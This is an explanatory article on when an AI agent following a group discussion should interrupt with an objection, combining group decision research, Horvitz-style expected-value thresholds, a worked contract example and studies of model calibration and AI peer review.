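# When an AI Agent Should Interrupt a Human Discussion with an Objection

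## The decision an AI observer of a discussion faces

An AI agent in a group discussion is a program, usually built on a large language model, that reads or hears a conversation among several people and can post its own messages. Until recently, such programs mostly waited for someone to address them. Some now follow the whole conversation and speak when they find reason to, so they can object, as a good colleague does in meetings. An *objection* is a message that gives the group a reason to think a claim or plan it is relying on is wrong. The difficulty is deciding when to object.

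When someone asks an assistant a question, they show that they want an answer and have time to read it, so the assistant only has to work out what to say. An agent following a discussion has no such request, so after every message it must decide whether to speak, and after most messages it should not. When it does speak, it takes up everyone's attention, including that of people with no interest in the point. Its silence matters too, because an agent that has read the plan, the contract and the past month of messages may be the only participant able to spot a flaw in the plan, whereas nobody blames an assistant in a private chat for missing a flaw in a plan it never saw.

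### Agents that speak unasked

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Tag, which puts Claude into channels (continuing group conversations) on the workplace messaging service Slack. People assign it work by typing "@Claude". *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) also describes an "ambient" setting, under which Claude flags information people may need from other channels and connected tools, and follows up on unresolved threads that have gone quiet. According to *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude always replies in direct messages, and it replies in any thread it has joined unless someone has told it to stop. In the main channel, it sometimes replies without a mention when it can answer a question or pick up a task.

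At first, a small classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, decided whether the AI should speak unprompted. It looked at each new message by itself and returned yes or no. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this method with two engineers chasing the same bug. One posts a theory and the other posts evidence that bears on it, but neither asks for help and neither has a free hour to check. A classifier that reads each message alone would see no reason to reply, even though the two messages together show work that nobody is doing.

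Since August 2026, Claude has used the rest of the channel, its memory and any standing instructions to choose among four moves: replying in the channel, starting longer work in a thread, passing the message to work already under way, or saying nothing. A reply in the channel has to be short, verifiable and new to the people there, which would also work fairly well as a first rule for objections. To improve these choices, Anthropic grades them on principles such as how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better suited to respond. It reports an improvement of roughly 30%, but the announcement gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often Claude still speaks or stays silent when it should not.

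Any member can switch off unprompted replies, and Claude stops following a channel closely once it has repeatedly found nothing to add there. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* recommends different settings for different channels. In a busy feedback channel, members might want Claude to answer everything, because people will correct a wrong answer but a missed question will go unanswered. In a planning channel, they might want it to stay quiet apart from a scheduled update. This advice makes sense for answering questions but fits objections less well, because a planning channel is where a group adopts the plans that most need checking.

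Facilitator, Microsoft's agent for Teams meetings, takes the initiative in narrower ways. According to Microsoft, it asks participants to set goals if it finds no agenda, runs a countdown timer, warns them when the meeting overruns, and notifies absent colleagues whose names have come up several times. Microsoft (2026) has also announced a feature that would detect when someone asks a factual question or expresses uncertainty and post an answer from a web search in the meeting chat. According to the roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026), Facilitator would first offer to find an answer and wait for a participant to select "Yes". Microsoft still listed the feature as in development on November 13, 2026.

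Neither company presents its agent mainly as a critic of plans, and objecting is harder than most of what these agents do unasked. An unanswered question is a sign that somebody wants help, and an agent can check the clock to see that a meeting has overrun. But a group about to approve a bad plan may give no sign of trouble, and may well sound cheerful and unanimous.

*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, comes closer to the problem by proposing "guardian angels", always-on systems that flag decisions people may seriously regret and respond in proportion, from doing nothing to giving an explicit warning. Forethought had individual users in mind and expected people to find such systems merely annoying until they became highly reliable. Groups outside the workplace may soon face the same question. *Newsroom AI agents should help people talk about the news* (Kwong,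 2026) predicts that news organizations will start placing agents in their community forums in 2027, and argues that they will need "interaction standards" for how the agents act as well as editorial standards for what they say.

### Why groups need objections

Groups often fail to catch their own mistakes, so an agent observing a discussion may be able to help. The reasons for these failures vary, and they affect what the agent could contribute.

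*Groupthink* occurs when the desire for agreement in a close-knit group overrides a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Members censor their own doubts, take others' silence as consent, and press anyone who questions the plan to conform. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea in the early 1970s from cases such as the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Before the invasion, Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, raised objections, got no response, and ended up playing down his own doubts.

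Park reviewed the 16 empirical studies of groupthink published by 1990 and found only partial support for the theory. Cohesiveness, the condition Janis thought most important, had no significant effect on its own in any of them. The observation that people keep doubts to themselves does not depend on the rest of the theory. An AI agent has no standing in the group to lose by voicing a doubt, but a model that has learned to please its users may still defer to them.

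The *Abilene paradox* takes its name from a story that the management expert Jerry Harvey told in 1974. On a hot afternoon in Coleman, Texas, a family drove 50 miles to Abilene for a bad dinner, and learned after they got home that none of them had wanted to go. Each had agreed because they wrongly thought the others were keen. This differs from groupthink, in which people persuade themselves that the plan is good. An agent could help a group like Harvey's family by raising a point that every member already knows but nobody has mentioned. If it had remarked that the drive was long and the day was hot, the family would have had an opening to agree.

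There is firmer experimental evidence for a third problem, the *hidden profile*, in which each member holds only part of the information needed to choose well, and the part everyone shares favors a worse choice. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight favorable attributes and each rival had four. When every member read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

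In another 38 groups, each member read all four of A's unfavorable attributes but only two of the eight favorable ones, with a different pair for each member. Together the four students still had all the information, and the experimenters had told them that others might hold information they lacked. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

In one version of the experiment, support for a weaker candidate rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterward. Stasser and Titus attributed such results to sampling, since a fact that four people know has four chances of being mentioned, while a fact that one person knows has only one. People also tend to mention facts that favor the option they already prefer.

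Other researchers have repeated the design many times. In a meta-analysis of 65 such studies, which appears in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information.

An AI observer seems well suited to this problem because it can read documents that no single member has read and bring the missing fact into the discussion. It is less certain that the group would use the fact. All seven of the groups that chose A despite divided information included at least two members who favored A from the start, which suggests that a single objector may struggle to change a group's mind.

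### The database example

Suppose five people at a company are about to approve moving a customer database to a new supplier. An AI agent following their discussion has read the contract and thinks it does not guarantee the return of the data, so the company might have no contractual right to get its customer records back if it later left the supplier. The agent has also noticed a trivial inconsistency in how the documents name the database, which would mislead nobody.

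The agent could be wrong about the contract. The guarantee may be in a schedule it has not seen, or in a clause it has misread. The agent also does not know everything the five people know. One of them may have settled the point with the supplier by phone, and another may already be typing the same question.

### What can result from speaking or staying silent

The result depends on whether the fault is real and on whether the group already has it in hand.

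| The situation | The agent objects | The agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A real fault that the group has not noticed | Correct objection | Miss |
| A real fault that the group has dealt with or is about to raise | Redundant objection | Correct silence |
| No fault | False alarm | Correct silence |

If the contract lacks the guarantee and none of the five has noticed, an objection is correct and silence is a miss. If the guarantee is in the schedule, an objection is a *false alarm* because the fault does not exist. If one of the five has already obtained the guarantee in a separate agreement, or was about to raise the gap, the agent has read the contract correctly but its objection is *redundant*.

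A group notices false alarms and redundant objections more than misses, because every one of them appears in the channel under the agent's name. A miss leaves no trace until the company asks for its data back, perhaps years later, and even then people may not connect the loss with the agent's silence. A developer who adjusts an agent in response to complaints will therefore hear far more about unwanted messages than about missing ones. Anthropic holds that "An annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one." That is probably right for routine chat, but it is much less obvious when the agent's silence means a company loses its customer records.

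Precision and recall measure an agent's performance over many such decisions. *Precision* is the share of the agent's objections that point to real faults. *Recall* is the share of real, unnoticed faults that the agent objects to. The *base rate* is the share of moments in a discussion that contain a real fault the group has not noticed.

In an invented example, an agent objects 20 times in a channel over a month, and 15 of the objections point to real faults, so its precision is 75%. The group already knew about five of those faults, so the agent caught ten that the group had missed. If the month's discussion contained 40 faults the group had missed, the agent's recall is ten out of 40, or 25%. If the channel carried 2,000 messages and each of the 40 faults appeared in a different one, the base rate is 2% per message.

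Redundant objections do not lower precision, so an agent can have high precision while mostly telling people what they already know. An agent that speaks only when nearly certain will usually gain precision and lose recall. Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to go back through the discussion and find the faults that both the group and the agent missed. The base rate depends mainly on the group and its work. A careful team reviewing a familiar contract leaves few faults for the agent to find, however capable the agent is.

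None of the three measures accounts for how much a fault matters. The database's name is inconsistent, and none of the five people has mentioned it. Objecting to this would count as correct and would improve the agent's precision and recall as much as objecting to the contract would, but it would interrupt five people over something that doesn't affect their decision.

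## Weighing the value of an objection against the cost of interrupting

Precision and recall give equal weight to the missing guarantee and the inconsistent name. Decision theory distinguishes them by *expected value*. An action's expected value is the sum of the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and the better action is the one with the higher expected value. In the late 1990s, researchers at Microsoft worked out how to apply this rule to interruptions from email alerts and animated assistants. Their method extends to objections with a few more terms, although these are often hard to quantify.

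### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains the rule through LookOut, a prototype that read a person's email and offered to schedule any meeting it mentioned. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the person wanted this help. Horvitz gave a value between 0 and 1 to each of the four combinations of whether the person wanted help and whether LookOut acted.

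Two differences between those values decide the matter. The *gain* is how much better off people are with help they want than without it. The *harm* is how much worse off they are with help they don't want than if LookOut had left them alone. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the person wants help exceeds a threshold, p*:

p* = harm / (harm + gain)

If unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good, an agent should help only when the probability that help is wanted is above 50%. If the good is nine times the harm, this threshold falls to 10%. The threshold is higher for someone absorbed in another task, because unwanted help does them more harm. It is lower for someone in a hurry, who loses more by going without help.

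LookOut could also ask the person before acting. A question is less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so asking is best when the probability that the person wants the action is in the middle range. LookOut would then stay silent below a lower threshold, act above an upper one, and ask in between. An agent that doubts its reading of a contract can likewise ask whether a schedule covers the return of the data.

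*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) applied this reasoning to announcing new email. People check their email anyway, so an alert is worth only what they gain by reading the message sooner. The method estimates how fast a message loses value, multiplies that by the delay the alert would avoid, and subtracts the cost of interrupting. If someone is about to open their inbox, an alert is worth almost nothing, however urgent the message. Similarly, interrupting with an objection gains little if the group is about to find the fault itself.

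*Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes the Notification Platform, a later Microsoft system that chose which of a person's devices to use for an alert. The system reduced the value of each alert to allow for information lost on a given device and for the chance that the person would never receive it. It then subtracted the cost of disruption and expressed the result in dollars. Similarly, an objection can have no effect even when it reaches everyone in a channel.

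### What the rule still lacks

Tao An's survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026) organizes research on always-on assistants around the same rule: intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. It identifies two groups of researchers who have barely cited each other. The first, working between 1999 and 2017, modeled the cost of interruption rigorously but lacked capable assistants. The second, working since 2024, has capable agents but has rediscovered only separate parts of that cost, such as false alarms, mental load on the user, or breaches of social norms. Nobody has combined these parts into a single cost.

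The survey also points out that general assistants have no agreed short-term outcome to train on. Health apps do, so they can learn when to prompt people by randomizing their prompts and measuring the effect on that outcome. This problem seems especially serious for objections, since the best result of one may be a contract dispute that never happens. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit cost term and shows, on 131.5 hours of seeded labels, that its scores can distinguish some simple policies. This tests the scoring method, but not whether people in a real discussion would agree with the scores.

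Recent designs still don't provide numbers for the value of acting or the cost of interrupting. *Time and Space* (2026), which proposes a memory system for personal agents, allows a reminder only if a deadline is near, the task is unfinished and the value exceeds the cost. The developer has to supply both numbers.

An evaluation that counts welcome interventions but ignores unwelcome ones can make a worse agent look better. *HALO* (2026) compared pairs of models at the same moments, using human verdicts on whether each choice to speak or stay silent was acceptable. One Gemini model intervened 29 percentage points more often than another, yet its share of acceptable choices was 15 points lower. It gained 6 points from interventions that people accepted but lost 21 by speaking when they would have accepted silence. Between two Qwen models, a similar increase in interventions came with a 14-point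 rise in the share of acceptable choices. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speaking more.

### A version for objections

An objection prevents a loss only if the fault is real, the group would otherwise have missed it, and the group acts on the objection. Let p (evidence), n (novelty) and h (heed rate) be the probabilities of these conditions. If all three hold, the group avoids a loss L, so the expected benefit of objecting is p·n·h·L.

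Reading and discussing the objection costs the group c, whether or not the agent is right. If the fault does not exist, there is a further cost f, such as the time someone spends checking a contract that was fine all along. This happens with probability 1 − p. The agent should therefore speak when

p·n·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the break-even probability, above which the agent should speak:

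p* = (c + f) / (n·h·L + f)

If c were zero, this would be Horvitz's threshold, with f as the harm and n·h·L as the gain. The c matters because even a correct objection takes up people's time. When c is larger than n·h·L, the break-even probability exceeds 100%, and the agent should stay silent even if it is certain that its objection is correct.

The numbers in this version of the database example are invented. Suppose p is 0.6, n is 0.5 and h is 0.4 for both faults. An interruption takes eight minutes from each of the five people, or 40 person-minutes, and a false alarm takes another 50. The missing guarantee would create 200 hours of work on average, perhaps because there is a one-in-five chance of having to rebuild the customer records, which would take 1,000 hours. The inconsistent name might create two hours of work, at a generous estimate.

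| | Contract fault | Naming fault |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided (L) | 200 hours | 2 hours |
| Expected benefit | 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| Expected cost | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Break-even probability (p*) | About 4% | Over 100% |
| Best choice | Speak | Stay silent |

The estimates for the contract can be very rough because the benefit is 24 times the cost, so any one of them could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer. The objection about the name is not worth its own interruption, even if the agent is sure of it. The agent could perhaps add it as a last line under the objection about the contract, when people have already stopped to read. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* makes a similar case for grouping messages into one alert, as long as the cost of the alert rises with the amount of information in it.

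The two faults have very different break-even probabilities, so a single cutoff on p would not suit both. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that, for proactive agents in general, a fixed threshold on the probability that someone needs help is not guaranteed to be best, because the quality of the help and the risks of giving it also vary.

The closest published relative of this formula comes from Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. Their agent estimates the probability that a person needs help and the probability that the person would accept an offer of it. Rearranged, their rule is to speak when

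P(need) × P(accept) × cost of missed help ≥ (1 − P(accept)) × cost of a false alarm

The left side is again a product of probabilities and a loss. But the rule includes no penalty for interrupting someone who welcomes the offer, and it treats acceptance as success. That is reasonable for offers of help but riskier for objections, because a group can reject a correct objection or accept a mistaken one.

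Fu and colleagues tested their agent on 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily life. About 23% of its interventions were false alarms, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and both caught at least 98% of the moments when help was wanted. Both the rule and special training contributed to this result. The researchers also tested thresholds alone, using estimates of need that they had not calibrated. (Estimates are calibrated if, for example, things given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.) A plain 50% cutoff did best, so a careful formula can do worse than a simple cutoff when the probabilities are poor. The 50% cutoff's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81%, compared with 70% for the threshold that varied with need and 47% for a fixed threshold based on costs.

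### Why the factors multiply

If an agent multiplies an objection's scores for importance, evidence and novelty, an objection with no novelty gets zero, which averaging doesn't ensure. Suppose an objection scores 9 out of 10 for importance, 9 for evidence and 0 for novelty, because someone raised the same point a minute ago. Repeating it is useless, but its average is 6, the same as for an objection that scores 6 on everything.

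The factors multiply because an objection helps only if every condition holds. If the fault is imaginary or nobody listens, the benefit is zero, however high the other factors are. Because p, n and h are probabilities, none can exceed 1. In the example, raising p from 0.6 to 1 would increase the benefit by only two-thirds, which could not make up for a novelty close to zero.

The multiplication is exact only if each estimate takes the earlier ones as given. So n is the chance that the group would miss the fault if it is real, and h is the chance that the group would act on an objection about a real fault it had missed. An agent that estimates the three probabilities separately can get the product wrong. For instance, people may act quickly on familiar problems but be slow to accept surprising ones, so they would heed novel objections less often than average.

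### Small probabilities of large losses

Unlike the probabilities, L has no upper limit, so a large enough loss can justify an objection based on very weak evidence. With a break-even probability of 4%, the agent should warn the group about the contract even if it thinks there is a 95% chance that the contract is fine. At p = 0.05, the expected benefit is two hours and the expected cost is about an hour and a half. If the agent followed the formula and raised 20 such objections, about 19 of them would be wrong.

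Larger imagined losses make the problem worse. If the loss were 2,000 hours instead of 200, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.4%. Almost any plan could go disastrously wrong in some way that has a 0.4% chance, and a language model can keep listing such ways. An agent also probably couldn't tell a 4% chance from a 0.4% chance by reading a contract.

The formula goes wrong because it includes the time that a false alarm wastes but omits the chance that people will be less likely to heed the agent's later objections. The 5% warning has a net value of about 33 minutes. If it lowered the heed rate from 40% to 39%, the expected benefit of the next well-supported objection of the same size would fall by 36 minutes, which would more than cancel the gain.

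In theory, one remedy is an interruption budget. Tang and colleagues limit the total interruption an agent may cause over time, which gives each interruption a *shadow price*, the value of the best other use of that part of the budget. Adding this shadow price to c raises the value every objection needs to justify interrupting. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) instead models people's decisions to switch an assistant off, so that the assistant can weigh that risk when deciding whether to give advice.

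### The value of waiting

An agent that stays silent can usually speak later, although the discussion so far has treated the choice as one between speaking now and never speaking. Tang and colleagues therefore count the value of watching a little longer and then choosing again as part of the value of silence. Speaking now has to be worth more than this, which is a stricter test than being worth more than permanent silence.

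Waiting helps if someone else raises the fault in the meantime. Suppose that if the guarantee is missing, there is an even chance that one of the five people will say so before the group approves the plan, and that if it is not missing, nobody will bring it up. Then 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), an agent that waits until just before the approval will find that someone else has already made the point. Each time this happens, the agent avoids a 40 person-minute interruption, so waiting saves 12 person-minutes on average.

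For the contract, waiting would save only 12 minutes, while the objection has an expected benefit of 24 hours. Even a 1% risk that the group will approve the plan before the agent speaks outweighs that saving. If the loss were ten hours instead of 200, speaking at once would have a net value of 12 minutes and waiting would raise it to 24 minutes, so the agent could accept up to a 50% chance of losing its opportunity to speak. The agent therefore has less reason to hold back out of politeness when more is at stake.

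In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005) described a general method for delaying alerts, in which a system holds each alert until the person is free or a deadline passes. They monitored 113 Microsoft employees over three working days and recorded 4,803 busy spells averaging 43 seconds, so a short wait would often avoid an interruption.

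Waiting another minute is worthwhile as long as the chance per minute that the person will become free, multiplied by the cost of interrupting, is greater than the rate at which the message is losing value. Depending on how these two rates change, the best deadline may be to alert the person at once, to wait until a particular time, or to wait however long it takes for the person to become free.

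When the interruption is an objection, the agent weighs the chance that someone else will raise the point instead of the chance that a person will become free. The value of an objection may also fall suddenly instead of gradually. An objection to the supplier's contract is worth about as much ten minutes before the company signs as it was an hour earlier, but much less ten minutes after the signing. *FLUID* (2026), which evaluates the timing of spoken guidance for people carrying out tasks, gives each intervention its own window, which opens at the first sign of need and closes when the help is no longer useful. An agent in a discussion would have to estimate when that window opens and closes, and *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) reports that models tend to speak too early.

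The agent can also use the time to look for the missing schedule without disturbing the group. If it finds the guarantee there, it avoids a false alarm. But a search is worth delaying for only if its result could change the agent's decision. Finding the guarantee would change it, but a slightly clearer reading of one clause would not, because the break-even probability is 4%.

### Reversibility

If the group can easily undo its decision, a mistake loses only the work needed to undo it. Suppose the company tries the new supplier for a month and keeps its own copy of the database. Discovering the gap in the contract during the trial might then lead to five hours of work instead of 200. The expected benefit of objecting falls to 36 minutes, less than the expected loss of an hour from interrupting, so the agent should let the trial begin. It can object shortly before the company deletes its own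 copy, when the potential loss is large again and there is little time left to prevent it.

The usual advice about proactive software can support this, although the two seem to conflict. In the university lecture *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu teaches that a system should lean toward acting when its errors are minor and reversible, and toward waiting when they are serious or permanent. This advice concerns the system's own errors, such as calling an ambulance for somebody who has not fallen. A mistaken objection is usually easy to withdraw, so the same reasoning favors speaking when the group is about to do something it cannot undo.

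Some objections are irreversible too. If the agent quotes a confidential contract in a channel whose members have no right to see it, it cannot undo the disclosure. Tang and colleagues rule out actions that are unauthorized or too likely to cause severe harm before comparing costs and benefits. Under this rule, no value of L could justify posting the quote, though the agent might still object privately to someone with access.

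### Novelty cuts both ways

If nobody else has raised a point, the group may need to hear it, or the five people may have left it out because they know it is wrong.

The waiting example shows both effects. In 100 similar discussions, the fault would be real in 60, and someone would raise it in 30 of those. Nobody would mention it in the other 70, and it would be real in 30 of them. By the time of the approval, the group's silence has therefore lowered p from 60% to 43%. It has also raised n from 0.5 to nearly 1, because there is hardly any time left for anyone else to speak. The expected benefit of objecting has risen from 24 hours to 34, even though the objection is now more likely to be wrong than right.

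How much the agent should learn from silence depends on what people have seen. If nobody has opened the contract, their silence is no evidence that it is sound, and p should stay at 60%. If the company's lawyer has read it and would have caught 95% of such gaps, p falls to about 7%. People also often leave out facts that only they know, as in Stasser and Titus's experiments, so silence is weaker evidence than it would be in a group that shared everything.

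Under the formula, the agent should still raise the point at 7%, because the break-even probability is even lower. But Horvitz's middle option now looks better than objecting to the whole group. The agent can ask the lawyer where the contract covers the return of the data, which takes a few minutes of one person's time and may settle the matter.

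## Judging an objection's importance, evidence and novelty

To use the formula, an agent must estimate L, p and n from the messages it has read and the documents it can open. Most evidence on how well language models make such estimates comes from related tasks, such as reviewing scientific papers and answering questions.

### Importance

The agent can work out how the group's upcoming decision would change if the doubtful claim were wrong. If the group would do the same thing anyway, L is zero. If it would choose differently, the documents may contain figures that narrow the estimate of L, such as the value of a contract, the number of customer records or the date after which the group cannot back out. Often there are no such figures, and the agent has to judge from the kind of problem.

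Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, sort these problems into eight "collaboration breakdowns". The examples below are invented.

| Breakdown | How it might appear in the database discussion |
|---|---|
| Conflict | One person wants the cheapest supplier and another wants the fastest |
| Uncertainty | People disagree about whether they are choosing a supplier or a shortlist |
| Underspecified plan | The group agrees to move the data but nobody takes on the job |
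| Forgotten constraint | The plan exceeds a budget the group set last month |
| Goal drift | Talk about the contract turns into talk about the company's website |
| Discussion loop | Two people keep repeating the same argument about price |
| Participation imbalance | The group is deciding without the company's lawyer |
| Risky commitment | The group is about to sign before checking how it would get its data back |

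Forgotten constraints and risky commitments are the most direct reasons for an agent to object, because in both cases the plan itself may be wrong. If the discussion is going in circles, the agent usually needs to summarize it instead, and if a lawyer is missing from the discussion, the agent needs to invite them.

After each message, the ProACT agent checks the conversation for a breakdown and decides whether to speak. If it speaks, it follows a written procedure for that type of breakdown, such as reminding people of a constraint, and posts a short message. Even when it finds a breakdown, the agent should stay silent if people are already dealing with the problem, the evidence is weak, or it would only repeat what someone has said.

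Yang and colleagues tested five models at 3,244 points in conversations. Half were labeled as points where the model should stay silent, and half as points where it should intervene. Most came from software discussions on GitHub and transcripts of meetings, and 800 were synthetic, with a planted breakdown. Language models proposed the labels, and two doctoral students settled the doubtful cases. Another language model judged the results. All five models did better with ProACT than when they simply wrote the next message. With Kimi K2.5, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 22% to 87%.

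Much of this gain probably came from letting the models stay silent. Without ProACT, GPT-5.4 replied at every point labeled for silence. With ProACT, it still replied at 39% of them, but the judge accepted at least 73% of those replies. It also stayed silent at roughly 28% of the points labeled for intervention, and the judge accepted 84% of those silences. The judge often disagreed with the labels in both directions, so it is hard to tell how good the decisions were.

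The categories also give little indication of the size of the loss, since a risky commitment could be a five-year contract or a restaurant booking. A prompt in *When Should AI Chime In?* grades contributions from "nice to have" to "essential", but a developer would still have to decide how many hours of avoided work "essential" represents.

### Evidence

The strongest basis for an objection is a contradiction with a source that people can check. If somebody writes that the supplier's notice period is 30 days but the contract specifies 90, the agent can quote the clause. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an agent that speaks aloud in group conversations and bases its interventions on whether the group is missing or misstating a verifiable fact. The agent could still be wrong if it has an old version of the contract, or if the two figures refer to different kinds of notice.

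Models also make mistakes when comparing a text with its source. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 2,675 AI-written texts with their sources and asked whether each text contradicted its source or made claims the source did not support. The model missed 5.9% of the faulty texts but flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. About 35% of the texts were faulty, so roughly 36% of its flags were wrong, and that share would rise if faults were rarer. Perplexity Decider, a much cheaper model, had almost the same average accuracy across faulty and sound texts, but it flagged 3.2% of the sound texts and missed 31.5% of the faulty ones. An agent built on GPT-6 Sol would therefore raise many false alarms, while one built on Decider would miss many real faults.

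An inference combines facts that don't reveal a problem on their own. For example, the move depends on the one engineer who knows the old database, she is on leave that week, and nobody has arranged cover, so the move will probably be late. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being true, there is only a 73% chance that all three are. The agent should list the facts separately so that someone who knows that cover has been arranged can correct that one without working through the rest.

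A claim that something is missing is also an inference, although it can look like a simple reading of a document. The agent can't quote a missing clause, so its conclusion depends on having searched everywhere the clause could be.

When the agent has only a hunch, it has neither a source nor a chain of reasoning to support its objection. It may just associate the plan with others that failed. A hunch is a good reason to search the documents, but the agent should generally not interrupt five people with it, because the only estimate of whether it is right is the model's own confidence.

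### How scientists rated AI criticisms

The most detailed test of AI criticism comes from peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from agents built on three AI models.

The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence given for it was sufficient. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

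| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. A limit of five criticisms per paper may have helped them, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and had no reason to leave out small points. A similar limit might also improve an agent's objections in a discussion. All three models are now several releases old, so newer ones may score higher.

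The scientists rated evidence only for criticisms they had already accepted as correct, so the high evidence scores do not mean that a well-documented criticism is likely to be correct. An AI reviewer can support a mistaken criticism with accurate quotations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a paper on air pollution and complained that it had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but another passage in the paper described the correction, with an equation. Of the scientists' 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, 37 were about criticisms like this one, which claimed that something was missing when the paper contained it. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to agents losing details as they summarize long collections of files.

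A more common complaint was that the AI reviewer misjudged importance. In 54 comments, it treated normal practice in a field as a fault, and in another 46 its demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. GPT-5.2, for example, criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to release it. An agent new to a company could make the same mistake by objecting that an approval is missing when nobody there has ever asked for one.

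The scientists also found importance the hardest quality to agree on. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time and on evidence 88%, but on significance only 60%. So even a reasonable estimate of L by an agent will often differ from some members' estimates.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The simplest way to get p is to ask the model how confident it is. Studies from 2026 mostly find that this number is too high, by an amount that depends on the model and the task.

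*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They dated from 2025 or earlier, and some later models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models using the Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better). The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score they would have got by guessing among the four answers and stating 25% confidence each time.

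Recent models still differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried in other material. But in the 46 cases where Fable 5's stated confidence was 80–89%, only about 65% of its answers were right.

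The gap can be much larger on difficult work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after checks, it estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and resolved 10%. The selection probably widened the gap, because the model was more likely to choose conjectures whose chances it had overestimated. An agent that raises only the objections it feels surest about can be overconfident for the same reason.

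Even so, the scores were useful for ranking. About 71% of the time, a conjecture the model resolved had a higher score than one it failed to resolve. Stated confidence may therefore help an agent choose which of several possible objections to check first, even when it is far too high to use as p.

An agent's confidence may not help even to rank its hunches. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on guessing an author's age from written answers. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong.

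Judging someone else's finished work is closer to what an objecting agent does. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the probability that proposed software changes would work. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the changes worked. An agent this overconfident about plans will miss faults. Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates, but GPT's fell by about the same amount for changes that worked and changes that failed, so it got no better at telling them apart. Prompts of this kind can also lead models to reject correct work.

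Overconfidence, by contrast, leads an agent to object too often. Suppose an agent puts p at 73% for a fault that would waste ten hours, and the other figures are the same as in the database example. Objecting is expected to save 88 minutes and lose 54, so the agent speaks. If such objections are right only 35% of the time, objecting is expected to save 42 minutes and lose over 70, so the agent should have stayed silent.

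Asking a model the same question again is a weak check on its answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to two models and then asked three more times for each answer. One model repeated four of its nine errors all three times, and the other repeated two of its eight. Rewording the question about confidence, with the answer unchanged, moved 4–9% of the scores across an 80% cutoff. Different models may not give independent opinions either. In the peer review study, pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different human reviewers.

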